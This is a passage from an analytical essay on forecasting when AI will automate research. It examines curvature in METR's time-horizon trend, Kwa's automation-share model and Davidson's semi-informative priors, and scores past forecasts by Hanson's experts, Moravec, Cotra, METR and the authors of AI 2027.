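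The table also treats every doubling as an equal step. If the doublings between 2 and 30 minutes were as easy as Fithian found, a rate that includes them may be too fast for the longer tasks ahead. This is a good objection to a trend that begins with GPT-4, at a few minutes, but a less convincing one to the four-month rate, which also fits the growth from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4.5, all of it above 30 minutes.

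### When doublings change length

If each doubling takes q times as long as the one before, and the first takes τ, then N doublings take

τ × (1 + q + q² + … + q^(N−1)) = τ × (1 − q^N) / (1 − q)

Growth is superexponential when q is below 1 and slows down when q is above 1. The table shows the months needed if the first doubling takes four months. The rows correspond roughly to the month, the year and the century in the table above.

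| Doublings to go | Each takes 10% less time than the last (q = 0.9) | Constant (q = 1) | Each takes 10% more time than the last (q = 1.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 19 | 24 | 31 |
| 9 | 25 | 36 | 54 |
| 16 | 33 | 64 | 144 |

A 10% change from one doubling to the next seems small. Over six doublings it moves the date by five to seven months. Over sixteen, the difference between speeding up and slowing down is more than nine years. For small changes, the effect on the date is about

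τ × N(N − 1)/2 × (q − 1)

Ignoring curvature in the trend causes an error in the arrival date that grows roughly with the square of the number of doublings, N. The date error from a wrong doubling time grows in proportion to N, and the error from a wrong distance does not grow with N. For distant targets, curvature can therefore matter more than the doubling time or the distance, the two inputs forecasters usually argue about.

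Curvature also changes how much the choice of target matters. With q = 0.9, infinitely many doublings take only 40 months, and raising the target from a one-year to a 100-year horizon delays the arrival date by just eight months. With q = 1.1, the same change delays it by seven and a half years. The sixteenth doubling alone takes less than a month with q = 0.9 and almost 17 months with q = 1.1.

Past data narrow q down a little. If each doubling took q times as long as the one before, the fall from 7.3 months per doubling between GPT-2 and GPT-4 to 5.0 months between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5 implies a q of about 0.94. The smaller fall on METR's original tasks implies about 0.97. Sixteen doublings starting at four months would take 42 months if q is 0.94 and 51 months if it is 0.97. METR's change of tasks therefore makes this forecast nine months earlier through its effect on q alone.

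These estimates use three models, too few to distinguish a single jump in the rate from a steady acceleration. If reinforcement learning caused one jump in 2024, q could be 1 both before and after it, and the century target would again take 64 months.

The AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, has the same weakness. One of its settings controls how the difficulty of each doubling changes as the horizon gets longer. According to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note by Thomas Kwa, changing that setting alone could move the arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049. Kwa does not think a forecast should be so sensitive to it, because he suspects the time horizon is too poorly defined for anyone to estimate the setting well.

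Kokotajlo's results from December 2025 show how the curve and the rate can offset each other. With his settings, including superexponential growth, the model put the automated coder in 2029. Switching to a plain exponential delayed it by five years, to 2034. Keeping the exponential but using the recent doubling time of about four months brought it forward by four years, to 2030. Someone who compares only the 2029 and 2030 forecasts could easily think that the curve hardly matters.

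His own median at the time was also 2030, for a different reason. He took the model's 2029 and added a year for caution.

### If the pace has already changed

METR has since examined Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA y ahora sus modelos* (2026). METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks almost twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

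This is stronger evidence of acceleration than the time horizons from earlier in 2026. METR is sure that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research, but calls that number very uncertain.

Caution is warranted because the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and because progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the later pace look faster by comparison. Anthropic also had the right to remove confidential material from the report, and METR says Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most useful, so outsiders have to rely on METR's judgement.

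If the time horizon sped up as much as the index, the date would be much earlier. A target 37 months away at the old pace would be 29 months away if progress were now 1.3 times as fast, and 12 months away if it were three times as fast. A single jump like this shortens the wait for every target by the same percentage. If AI continues to speed up its own development, each doubling will take less time than the last, so the wait will shrink by a larger percentage for more distant targets. One comparison between two periods is not enough to tell a single jump from continuing acceleration.

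Naam would expect the opposite error, since he finds slower growth on real research tasks than on benchmarks. Both findings could be correct if progress accelerated on tasks that computers can score while the rest of research improved more slowly. The right rate would then depend on which kind of work the target describes.

### Replacing the horizon with the share of research automated

Kwa's response to the sensitivity of the AI Futures Model was to build a simpler one without time horizons. It has 8 parameters instead of 33, and it forecasts when AI will automate 99% of AI research and development. Two equations do most of the work:

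S′ = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

f = σ(v × (ln(C × S) − ln E))

S is the efficiency of AI software and S′ is how fast it grows. L is the number of human researchers, C is computing power, and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the tasks AI can't do, so when AI does half the tasks, twice as many people are available for each of the rest. The exponents α and ζ set how much extra labour and computing power help, respectively. A larger β means improvements become harder to find as software gets better.

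The second equation converts ability into automation. C × S is effective computing power, E is the amount of it at which AI can do half of the tasks, and σ is the same S-shaped function that METR uses to fit its success curves. The parameter v, which Kwa calls automation velocity, sets how quickly automation rises with effective computing power. To go from 50% to 73% automation, effective computing power has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa allows 1/v to range from 1.5 to 4.2, so the required growth is between 4.5-fold and 67-fold.

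The median date for 99% automation is in 2032. (The note says late 2032 in its summary and mid-2032 further down.) A constant-rate calculation gets close to it. Kwa assumes that at the beginning of 2026 software efficiency was growing 5-fold a year and computing power 2.6-fold, which makes 13-fold for the two together. The equation for f turns into a straight line if one measures automation in log-odds, ln(f / (1 − f)). At constant growth, the time remaining is therefore

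years remaining = (log-odds of target − log-odds of starting point) / (v × ln 13)

This calculation again divides a distance by a rate, but it measures progress by the share of research automated instead of the time horizon. The table applies it to a target of 99%, using the ends of Kwa's ranges and the midpoint for 1/v.

| Share automated in January 2026 | Years if 1/v = 1.5 | Years if 1/v = 2.85 | Years if 1/v = 4.2 |
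|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 3.3 | 6.3 | 9.3 |
| 50% | 2.7 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

With both inputs in the middle of their ranges, the method gives an arrival date 5.7 years away, in autumn 2031. That is about a year earlier than the median of Kwa's simulations, which also let the growth of efficiency and computing power change.

The choice of starting share moves the date by about a year in the middle column, while 1/v moves it by five or six. The parameter 1/v determines how much effective computing power separates today's AI from the target. In Kwa's own sensitivity analysis, high values of 1/v and β delay the date most, and the other parameters have only modest effects.

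The date also depends on the choice of target. Kwa drops the time horizon, so he doesn't have to decide whether a month or a century of work is enough, but he still has to choose a percentage of automation. With 1/v at its midpoint, choosing 90% instead of 99% would make the date 2.7 years earlier, and choosing 99.9% would make it 2.6 years later.

The starting share is also hard to measure. Kwa suggests, among other methods, asking employees of AI companies how much AI speeds them up. In his model, a speed-up of 1.33 means that AI does 25% of the work, and a speed-up of 2 means 50%. Infobae reported that in informal polls in October 2026, Anthropic employees said the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast. Taken literally, a speed-up of 12 would mean a share of 92%. At the midpoint of 1/v, the share would then reach 99% in only 2.4 years, about half the time it would take from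 50%. METR considered these answers very weak evidence. People put little effort into them, and speeding up one person's work does not speed up the company by the same amount.

Kwa's model has an advantage over the AI Futures Model because researchers could in principle measure its inputs directly. They could run controlled trials of the speed-up every few months, or list which tasks AI takes over each year. He says the values are basically educated guesses for now, taken from other forecasting models and from asking people. He built the model in about 15 hours and puts little weight on the exact dates. He also thinks it isn't feasible to test the model against past data, because AI did so little of the research before 2025.

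Even so, Kwa thinks any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress hits a wall or people deliberately slow it. The agreement between models is weak support for this, since some of his inputs came from the other models. In his analysis, a value of 1/v above 3.6 pushes the median date to 2036. Both his own range for 1/v and the 2.1 to 4.2 that David Rein favours include values that high.

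### A chance of success each year

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, uses no measure of how far AI has come. He defines AGI as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, for the same money or less. He then asks what someone should believe if they know how long researchers have tried to build it, and with what resources, but know nothing about their progress except that they have not succeeded.

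In the simplest version, each year of research is a trial with the same unknown chance of success. The forecaster begins with an estimate of this chance, the first-trial probability, and lowers it after each failure. If the first-trial probability is 1/X and researchers have failed for n years, the chance of success in the next year is

1 / (X + n/k)

The number k, which Davidson calls virtual successes, sets how slowly the forecaster's opinion changes. In an example from Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), 100 failures lower a first estimate of 1/100 to 1/200 if k is 1, but only to 1/110 if k is 10. Davidson mostly uses a k of 1.

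An older rule by the mathematician Laplace corresponds to a first-trial probability of one half. Counting from 1956, when AI research began as a field, it gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2036. But applied in 1956, it would have given a 50% chance of success in the first year and a 91% chance within ten, which is more than anyone should expect of an ambitious research project.

Davidson therefore bases the first-trial probability on other projects, such as mathematical conjectures and technologies that whole scientific fields set out to build. In one group of 11 successful examples, the median time to completion was 75 years. He considers each comparison fairly weak, but uses them together to estimate a range of 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central estimate.

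With 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4%. With 1/100 it is 9%, and with 1/1000 a little over 1%. No other input has as much effect once the forecaster chooses plausible values. (Epoch AI's explanation gives Davidson's best guess for the first-trial probability as 4%, apparently by confusing it with the result. A first-trial probability of 4% would give about 15% by 2036.)

The first-trial probability in Davidson's method plays much of the role of a judgement of the form "I'm x% of the way", although he lists avoiding such judgements as a strength. To choose it, a forecaster estimates the total difficulty instead of the remaining distance, without looking at any progress. When k is 1, a first-trial probability of 1/300 gives an even chance of success within 299 years of starting. Choosing 1/100 instead cuts that time to about a third.

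The rate of progress also affects the estimate again if trials are defined as something other than years. In two other versions, Davidson counts each 1% increase in the total amount of AI research, or in the computing power behind the largest AI system, as a trial. His central estimates for the probability of AGI by 2036 then rise to 8% and 15%, respectively, because he expects both quantities to grow quickly, producing many trials. When he combines the three versions and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he gets 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

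In constant-rate extrapolation, the forecast arrival gets one year closer with each year that progress stays on trend, whereas in the calendar-year version of Davidson's method, each year without AGI makes the median wait one year longer. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the median wait was 299 years in 1956 and 364 years by the end of 2020.

That is reasonable for someone who knows nothing about progress, but someone who has watched the time horizon grow from seconds to hours has more information. Davidson acknowledges that his method excludes evidence about how close AGI is and how fast it is approaching, which some people consider the most important evidence. In 2021 he thought this made his near-term probabilities too high, because AI systems were then far less capable than AGI. The same omission could now make them too low.

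Epoch AI advises against the method when a forecaster knows what fraction of the progress is complete, and adds that this fraction is hard to quantify for AGI. Davidson intends his result as a starting point for people to update with other evidence. To update it with the time-horizon trend, they would need to estimate how likely that trend would be both if AGI were near and if it were far off, which again requires a view about the horizon AGI needs.

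## How past constant-rate forecasts have turned out

Most arrival dates from constant-rate forecasts are still in the future, but several of the forecasts also imply predictions for the years since they were made. When a forecast is wrong, the forecaster may have misjudged how far away the target was, the rate may have changed, or the scale may have measured the wrong thing.

### Three of Hanson's subfields

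The table takes four of the answers on Hanson's list and continues each to 2026 at its own pace.

| Subfield (expert, year of the answer) | Share covered in the previous 20 years | Share by 2026 at the same pace |
|---|---|---|
| Analogical reasoning (Mitchell, 2012) | 5% | 8.5% |
| Language (Cardie, 2013) | 20% | 33% |
| Language (Kautz, 2016) | 10% | 15% |
| Robotic grasping (Dollar, 2014) | under 1% | under 1.6% |

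Constant-rate forecasts were most clearly wrong about language. In 2025 GPT-5 got full marks for reading and writing on the test by Hendrycks and colleagues, which measures AI against a well-educated adult. If those marks are right, the field took about twelve years to cover the 80% that Cardie estimated remained, moving nearly seven times as fast as before. By Kautz's estimate, it covered the remaining 90% in nine years, twenty times as fast as before.

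Cardie and Kautz may have had more in mind than the test covers, such as Norvig's deeper question answering. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, also finds that evaluations meant to stay hard for years saturate in months. Such quick saturation can mean that progress is fast or that the tests are too easy.

The most impressive system Hanson saw at the 2012 conference wrote sentences about simple videos. Human judges rated 26.7% of the sentences true, and only 7.9% described something important in the video. Today's models routinely describe such videos, yet in late 2025 the best ones did only slightly better than chance at judging whether the events in a video were physically possible. One could say the field is close to understanding video or far from it, depending on which of these tasks counts as understanding.

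The closest we have to a score for analogical reasoning is GPT-5's 7 out of 10 for on-the-spot reasoning, which includes working out a rule from examples. This isn't comparable to the 8.5%, though it looks far higher, because a mark on a human test doesn't measure how much of Mitchell's path has been covered. People also still dispute whether a model that finds the rule is reasoning as a person would.

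Grasping is harder to judge because the ten-ability test has no physical tasks. Robots still seem to handle a much narrower range of objects than people do, so Dollar's low estimate may have held up best of the four.

The language forecast could have been wrong about the rate, if progress sped up, or about the scale, if the early work covered more of the path than it seemed to. The answers can't show which, because a single percentage sets both. One warning sign in the answers was Kautz's 2016 report that language research had accelerated noticeably over the previous five years. AI Impacts wrote in the summary of its table of answers that only one expert saw any acceleration, but the table shows four.

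Hanson had still not shortened his forecast in 2019, when he said in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* that human-level AI was at least a century away and perhaps several. He also doubted that progress would be lumpy enough for it to arrive without much warning. This was a year before GPT-3, so he was not responding to the language models that make the pace in his survey look slow. His forecast of centuries remains untested because it concerns half of all subfields, not just language.

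### What Moravec changed

Forecasters who compare computers with the brain have a longer record. According to the AI Futures Project, Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted AGI for 2010 in his 1988 book *Mind Children* and changed the date to 2040 in 1999, which would be a thirty-year delay in the space of eleven years. Moravec gives a different history in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), and the table summarises it.

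| When he made the estimate | Operations per second to match the brain | Machine he had in mind | Expected date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A million linked chips, built with an Apollo-sized budget | about 10 years later |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, if AI got as much effort as weapons research | about 20 years later |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | 2020 or 2030 |
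| 1990s, for his book *Robot* | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | about 2030 |

The brain estimate rose because he changed how he made it. At first he counted switching operations. In the 1980s he started from the retina, whose detection of edges and motion he could compare with computer vision programs. Matching the retina took about 10^9 operations per second, and he scaled that up to the whole brain by the number of neurons. In the 1990s he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate tenfold.

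His target price also fell tenfold, so between the two books the target became a hundred times harder in operations per dollar. In 1974 he had charted the price of transistors falling a hundredfold every decade. At that rate, the harder target would have pushed his forecast back ten years. The date hardly moved because data from the 1990s showed computing getting cheaper faster than before, so his errors in the target and the rate largely cancelled out.

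The year 2010 does not appear in this account. It most likely refers to brain-scale computing power in a very expensive machine, which would arrive long before a cheap one. In his 1999 article *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec gives 2040 as the year by which he expects a freely moving machine with a human being's intellectual abilities. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), he expected cheap machines to have sufficient hardware in the 2020s. Much of the apparent slip from 2010 to 2040 is therefore a change in what was being forecast.

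His earliest dates did fail because, although the price of computing fell roughly as he expected, AI laboratories used the savings to buy cheaper machines instead of faster ones. Their computers stayed at about a million operations per second for decades. A forecast based on falling computing prices therefore also depends on laboratories continuing to spend.

### Was the brain a good target?

The AI Futures Project thinks this way of forecasting has "a surprisingly good track record". Besides Moravec, it credits the inventor Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind. In about 2000, both predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s. The project judges these forecasts against what the forecasters' contemporaries would probably have said.

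Moravec compares well with his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, who held that existing computers were already fast enough and that AI needed only theoretical breakthroughs. According to Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, Moravec says AI is broadly on the track he predicted and will not take much longer. He also admits that he wrongly expected programmers to write advanced AI as separate modules, each with its own function, and did not foresee that neural networks would learn their abilities from data.

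Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the risks of AI, uses the same record to argue against the method. The wiki page *Moore's Law* summarizes his case. Moravec's projection of computing power for 2010 came true in 2008, and his estimate of the brain's computing power was within a factor of a hundred of the one Cotra used three decades later, but human-level AI still did not arrive. By Moravec's own count, several supercomputers had passed 10^13 operations per second in the early 2000s, so the hardware arrived even earlier than Yudkowsky allows.

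Yudkowsky's objection is decisive against the 2010 date, if Moravec meant it as a date for AI. Moravec used a good rate and a measurable scale, but matching the brain's speed was the wrong target, or at best part of the right one. A computer as fast as a brain still needs software, and with neural networks that means a long and expensive training run. The objection has less force against Kurzweil and Legg, whose dates have not yet passed. In *Rise of the Robots*, Moravec made a smaller forecast that by 2010 person-sized robots with roughly a lizard's abilities would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the garbage. No such household robot was in general use by then.

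Cotra dealt with part of this problem by changing the target from running a brain to training one, but she underestimated how fast algorithms would improve. She expected 30% a year, while the true figure was about 200%, according to a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander quoted in a comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. Alexander finds that she came close on how much companies would spend and how much computation a dollar would buy.

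Over five years, growth of 30% a year makes algorithms 3.7 times as efficient, while growth of 200% makes them 243 times as efficient, a difference of six doublings of effective computing power. Alexander traces the error to a single paper that measured progress on AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. Matching AlexNet was easy by then and most of the quick gains had already been made, while algorithms for harder tasks were improving much faster. Cotra had said algorithmic progress was the input she was least sure of.

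### One year of METR's trend

METR's trend is a cleaner test because the starting point, the rate and the result all come from one organisation. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had a 50% horizon of 60 minutes, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 a little over eleven months later. The 80% column starts from the 15 minutes that Lifland and Jurkovic used for March 2025.

| | 50% success | 80% success |
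|---|---|---|
| Horizon in early 2025 | 60 min | 15 min |
| Projection at 7 months per doubling | 3.1 h | 46 min |
| Projection at 4 months per doubling | 7.2 h | 1 h 48 min |
| METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 h | 1 h 3 min |

At 50% success, both projections were too low. The projection from the four-month rate still falls within the confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which runs from 5 to 66 hours, but the one from the seven-month rate falls below it. This check doesn't depend on the distance or the scale, so the long-run rate was too slow for that year.

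The result was less dramatic for the 80% horizon, which doubled about every five and a half months and ended between the two projections, closer to the slower one. The seven-month rate would have been a better forecast than the four-month rate for someone who cared about reliable work.

The comparison is approximate. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and lowered its figures for recent models by up to a fifth. Its first 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 had been 14 and a half hours. The 80% figure in the table predates the correction. A reduction of a fifth is only a third of a doubling, so the correction does not bring the results at 50% success into line with the seven-month projection.

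The four-month rate was a real prediction in one respect, since METR's first graph showed it before any of these models existed. But METR's main published result was the seven-month rate, and with two rates to choose from, it is easy to pick the more accurate one afterwards.

### Grading AI 2027

The forecasters behind *AI 2027* went back to their scenario and scored it. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), from February, gives each measurable prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality kept up with the scenario and 0.5 means that it moved half as fast. The overall pace was about 65%, with large differences between predictions:

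- Revenue was slightly ahead. OpenAI reached about $20 billion a year, against a prediction of $18 billion.
- The company's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months later than in the scenario.
- On SWE-bench Verified, the scenario had the best score rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, so it gained 2.5 points instead of 13.
- METR's 80% horizon moved at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the original model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve that the forecasters had published, which contained an error.

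The overall figure depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project averaged within categories first, because seven of its 15 predictions concerned computing power. The plain mean of all 15 is 75%, and the median is 84%.

Outside forecasters made some of the same mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* analyses a survey that the website AI Digest ran on progress in 2025. Respondents expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified to be 88% by the end of the year, but it was 81%. They also underestimated the combined revenue of AI companies by about half.

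The speed-up that AI gives to AI research was among the worst-scoring items because the forecast assumed too high a starting level. In a reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project explains that it published the scenario before METR's experiment in which AI tools slowed programmers down. It now thinks the speed-up in late 2025 was about what it had assumed for early 2025. The speed-up grew during the year, but from a lower level than assumed, and a single pace figure combines that initial error with slow growth.

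In August 2026 the AI Futures Project scored the scenario again and got 70–90%, with 75% as its working figure. The second scoring left out older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, on which the scenario had done badly, so the increase doesn't clearly show that actual progress caught up with the scenario.

The forecasters also use this pace to project a date, which is a constant-rate extrapolation measured in scenario time. At 75% of the scenario's pace, they expect the automated coder in mid-2027, and at 60%, in early 2028. Both dates fit a start in April 2025 with about 20 months of scenario time left to cover, since 20 / 0.75 is about 27 months and 20 / 0.6 is about 33. The calculation assumes that real progress will stay at the same fraction of the scenario's pace, even though the scenario itself accelerates.

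### Revisions that owed little to new evidence

Between April and December 2025, the AI Futures Project pushed back its forecast for full coding automation by three to five years. The group says its views changed more because of improvements to its model than because of anything it had observed. With Lifland's median settings, the old model predicted that the superhuman coder would arrive in January 2027, and the new one predicted December 2031.

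About two of those five years came from expecting AI to speed up research less before coding is fully automated. The old model had ignored diminishing returns to software research and had a bug that exaggerated the speed-up from intermediate systems. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, and one from projecting slower growth in computing power and staff. Updated parameters added the last year, including 0.6 years because the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than expected. Those 0.6 years, about an eighth of the total, are the only part the group ties directly to a measured trend.

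The next revision, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), went the other way and moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. The first reason it lists is the switch to METR's enlarged task set, which changed the measured horizons of existing models. Kokotajlo also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would require, which contributed to the change. So even a shift of a year and a half in three months may be weak evidence of how much AI improved during those months.

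### Two forecasts for the end of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed its panel between 20 April and 11 May 2026. The panel's median forecasts for the best 80% horizon at the end of the year were 3 to 3.5 hours, a little over one doubling from the starting point of 1.5 hours. That pace is close to METR's long-run rate.

METR's best 80% time horizon for May was already 3.1 hours, so the forecast for December had almost come true while the panel was still answering, or within weeks of it. The forecast's starting point was out of date by a whole doubling, and its rate may also have been too slow. From 3.1 hours in mid-May, the horizon would reach about 6.5 hours by the end of December if it doubled every seven months, and about 11 hours if it doubled every four.

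*AI 2027* erred in the opposite direction. According to the AI Futures Project's February grading, a central run of the original model at the scenario's speed has the 80% horizon reaching 120 hours, or about three working weeks, by the end of 2026. That is more than five doublings above the panel's forecast for that date. To get there from 3.1 hours in May, the horizon would have to double every six weeks. In February the same run had looked almost exactly right, with actual progress at 1.04 times the run's pace. The run's growth is superexponential but stayed close to an ordinary exponential at first, so the early agreement could not show which curve was correct.

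The scenario's revenue forecast for 2026 looks much better. It predicted that the leading AI company would reach $55 billion a year. OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $105 billion by August, so the larger of the two had at least $52.5 billion with four months left in the year.

### How much six forecasts can establish

Four of these forecasts were too slow: the answers about language, Cotra's figure for algorithms, METR's seven-month rate at 50% success, and the panel's horizon for December. *AI 2027* and the 2010 date attributed to Moravec were too fast. This split is weak evidence that constant-rate forecasts usually give dates that are too late, because an unbiased method would be too slow in at least four cases out of six about a third of the time by chance.

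Even that calculation is generous, because it assumes the cases are independent. The four slow forecasts all missed the same burst of progress in language models. The panel's question and part of the *AI 2027* grading both rely on METR's horizon. If METR's tasks overstate AI systems' abilities by more as the systems improve, several of these verdicts would change together.

These cases are also a biased sample. People remember Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg because their dates now look plausible. A fair test would include everyone who, between 1970 and 2000, extrapolated computing power to predict when it would match the brain's, including Moravec's own forecasts from the 1970s. Those forecasts depended on funding that never came, but a forecaster can use such a condition to excuse almost any date that fails.

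Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. The obvious remedy is to publish numbers in advance and score them later, as the AI Futures Project does. The project's results would be more convincing if someone else scored the predictions and the list stayed the same from round to round.
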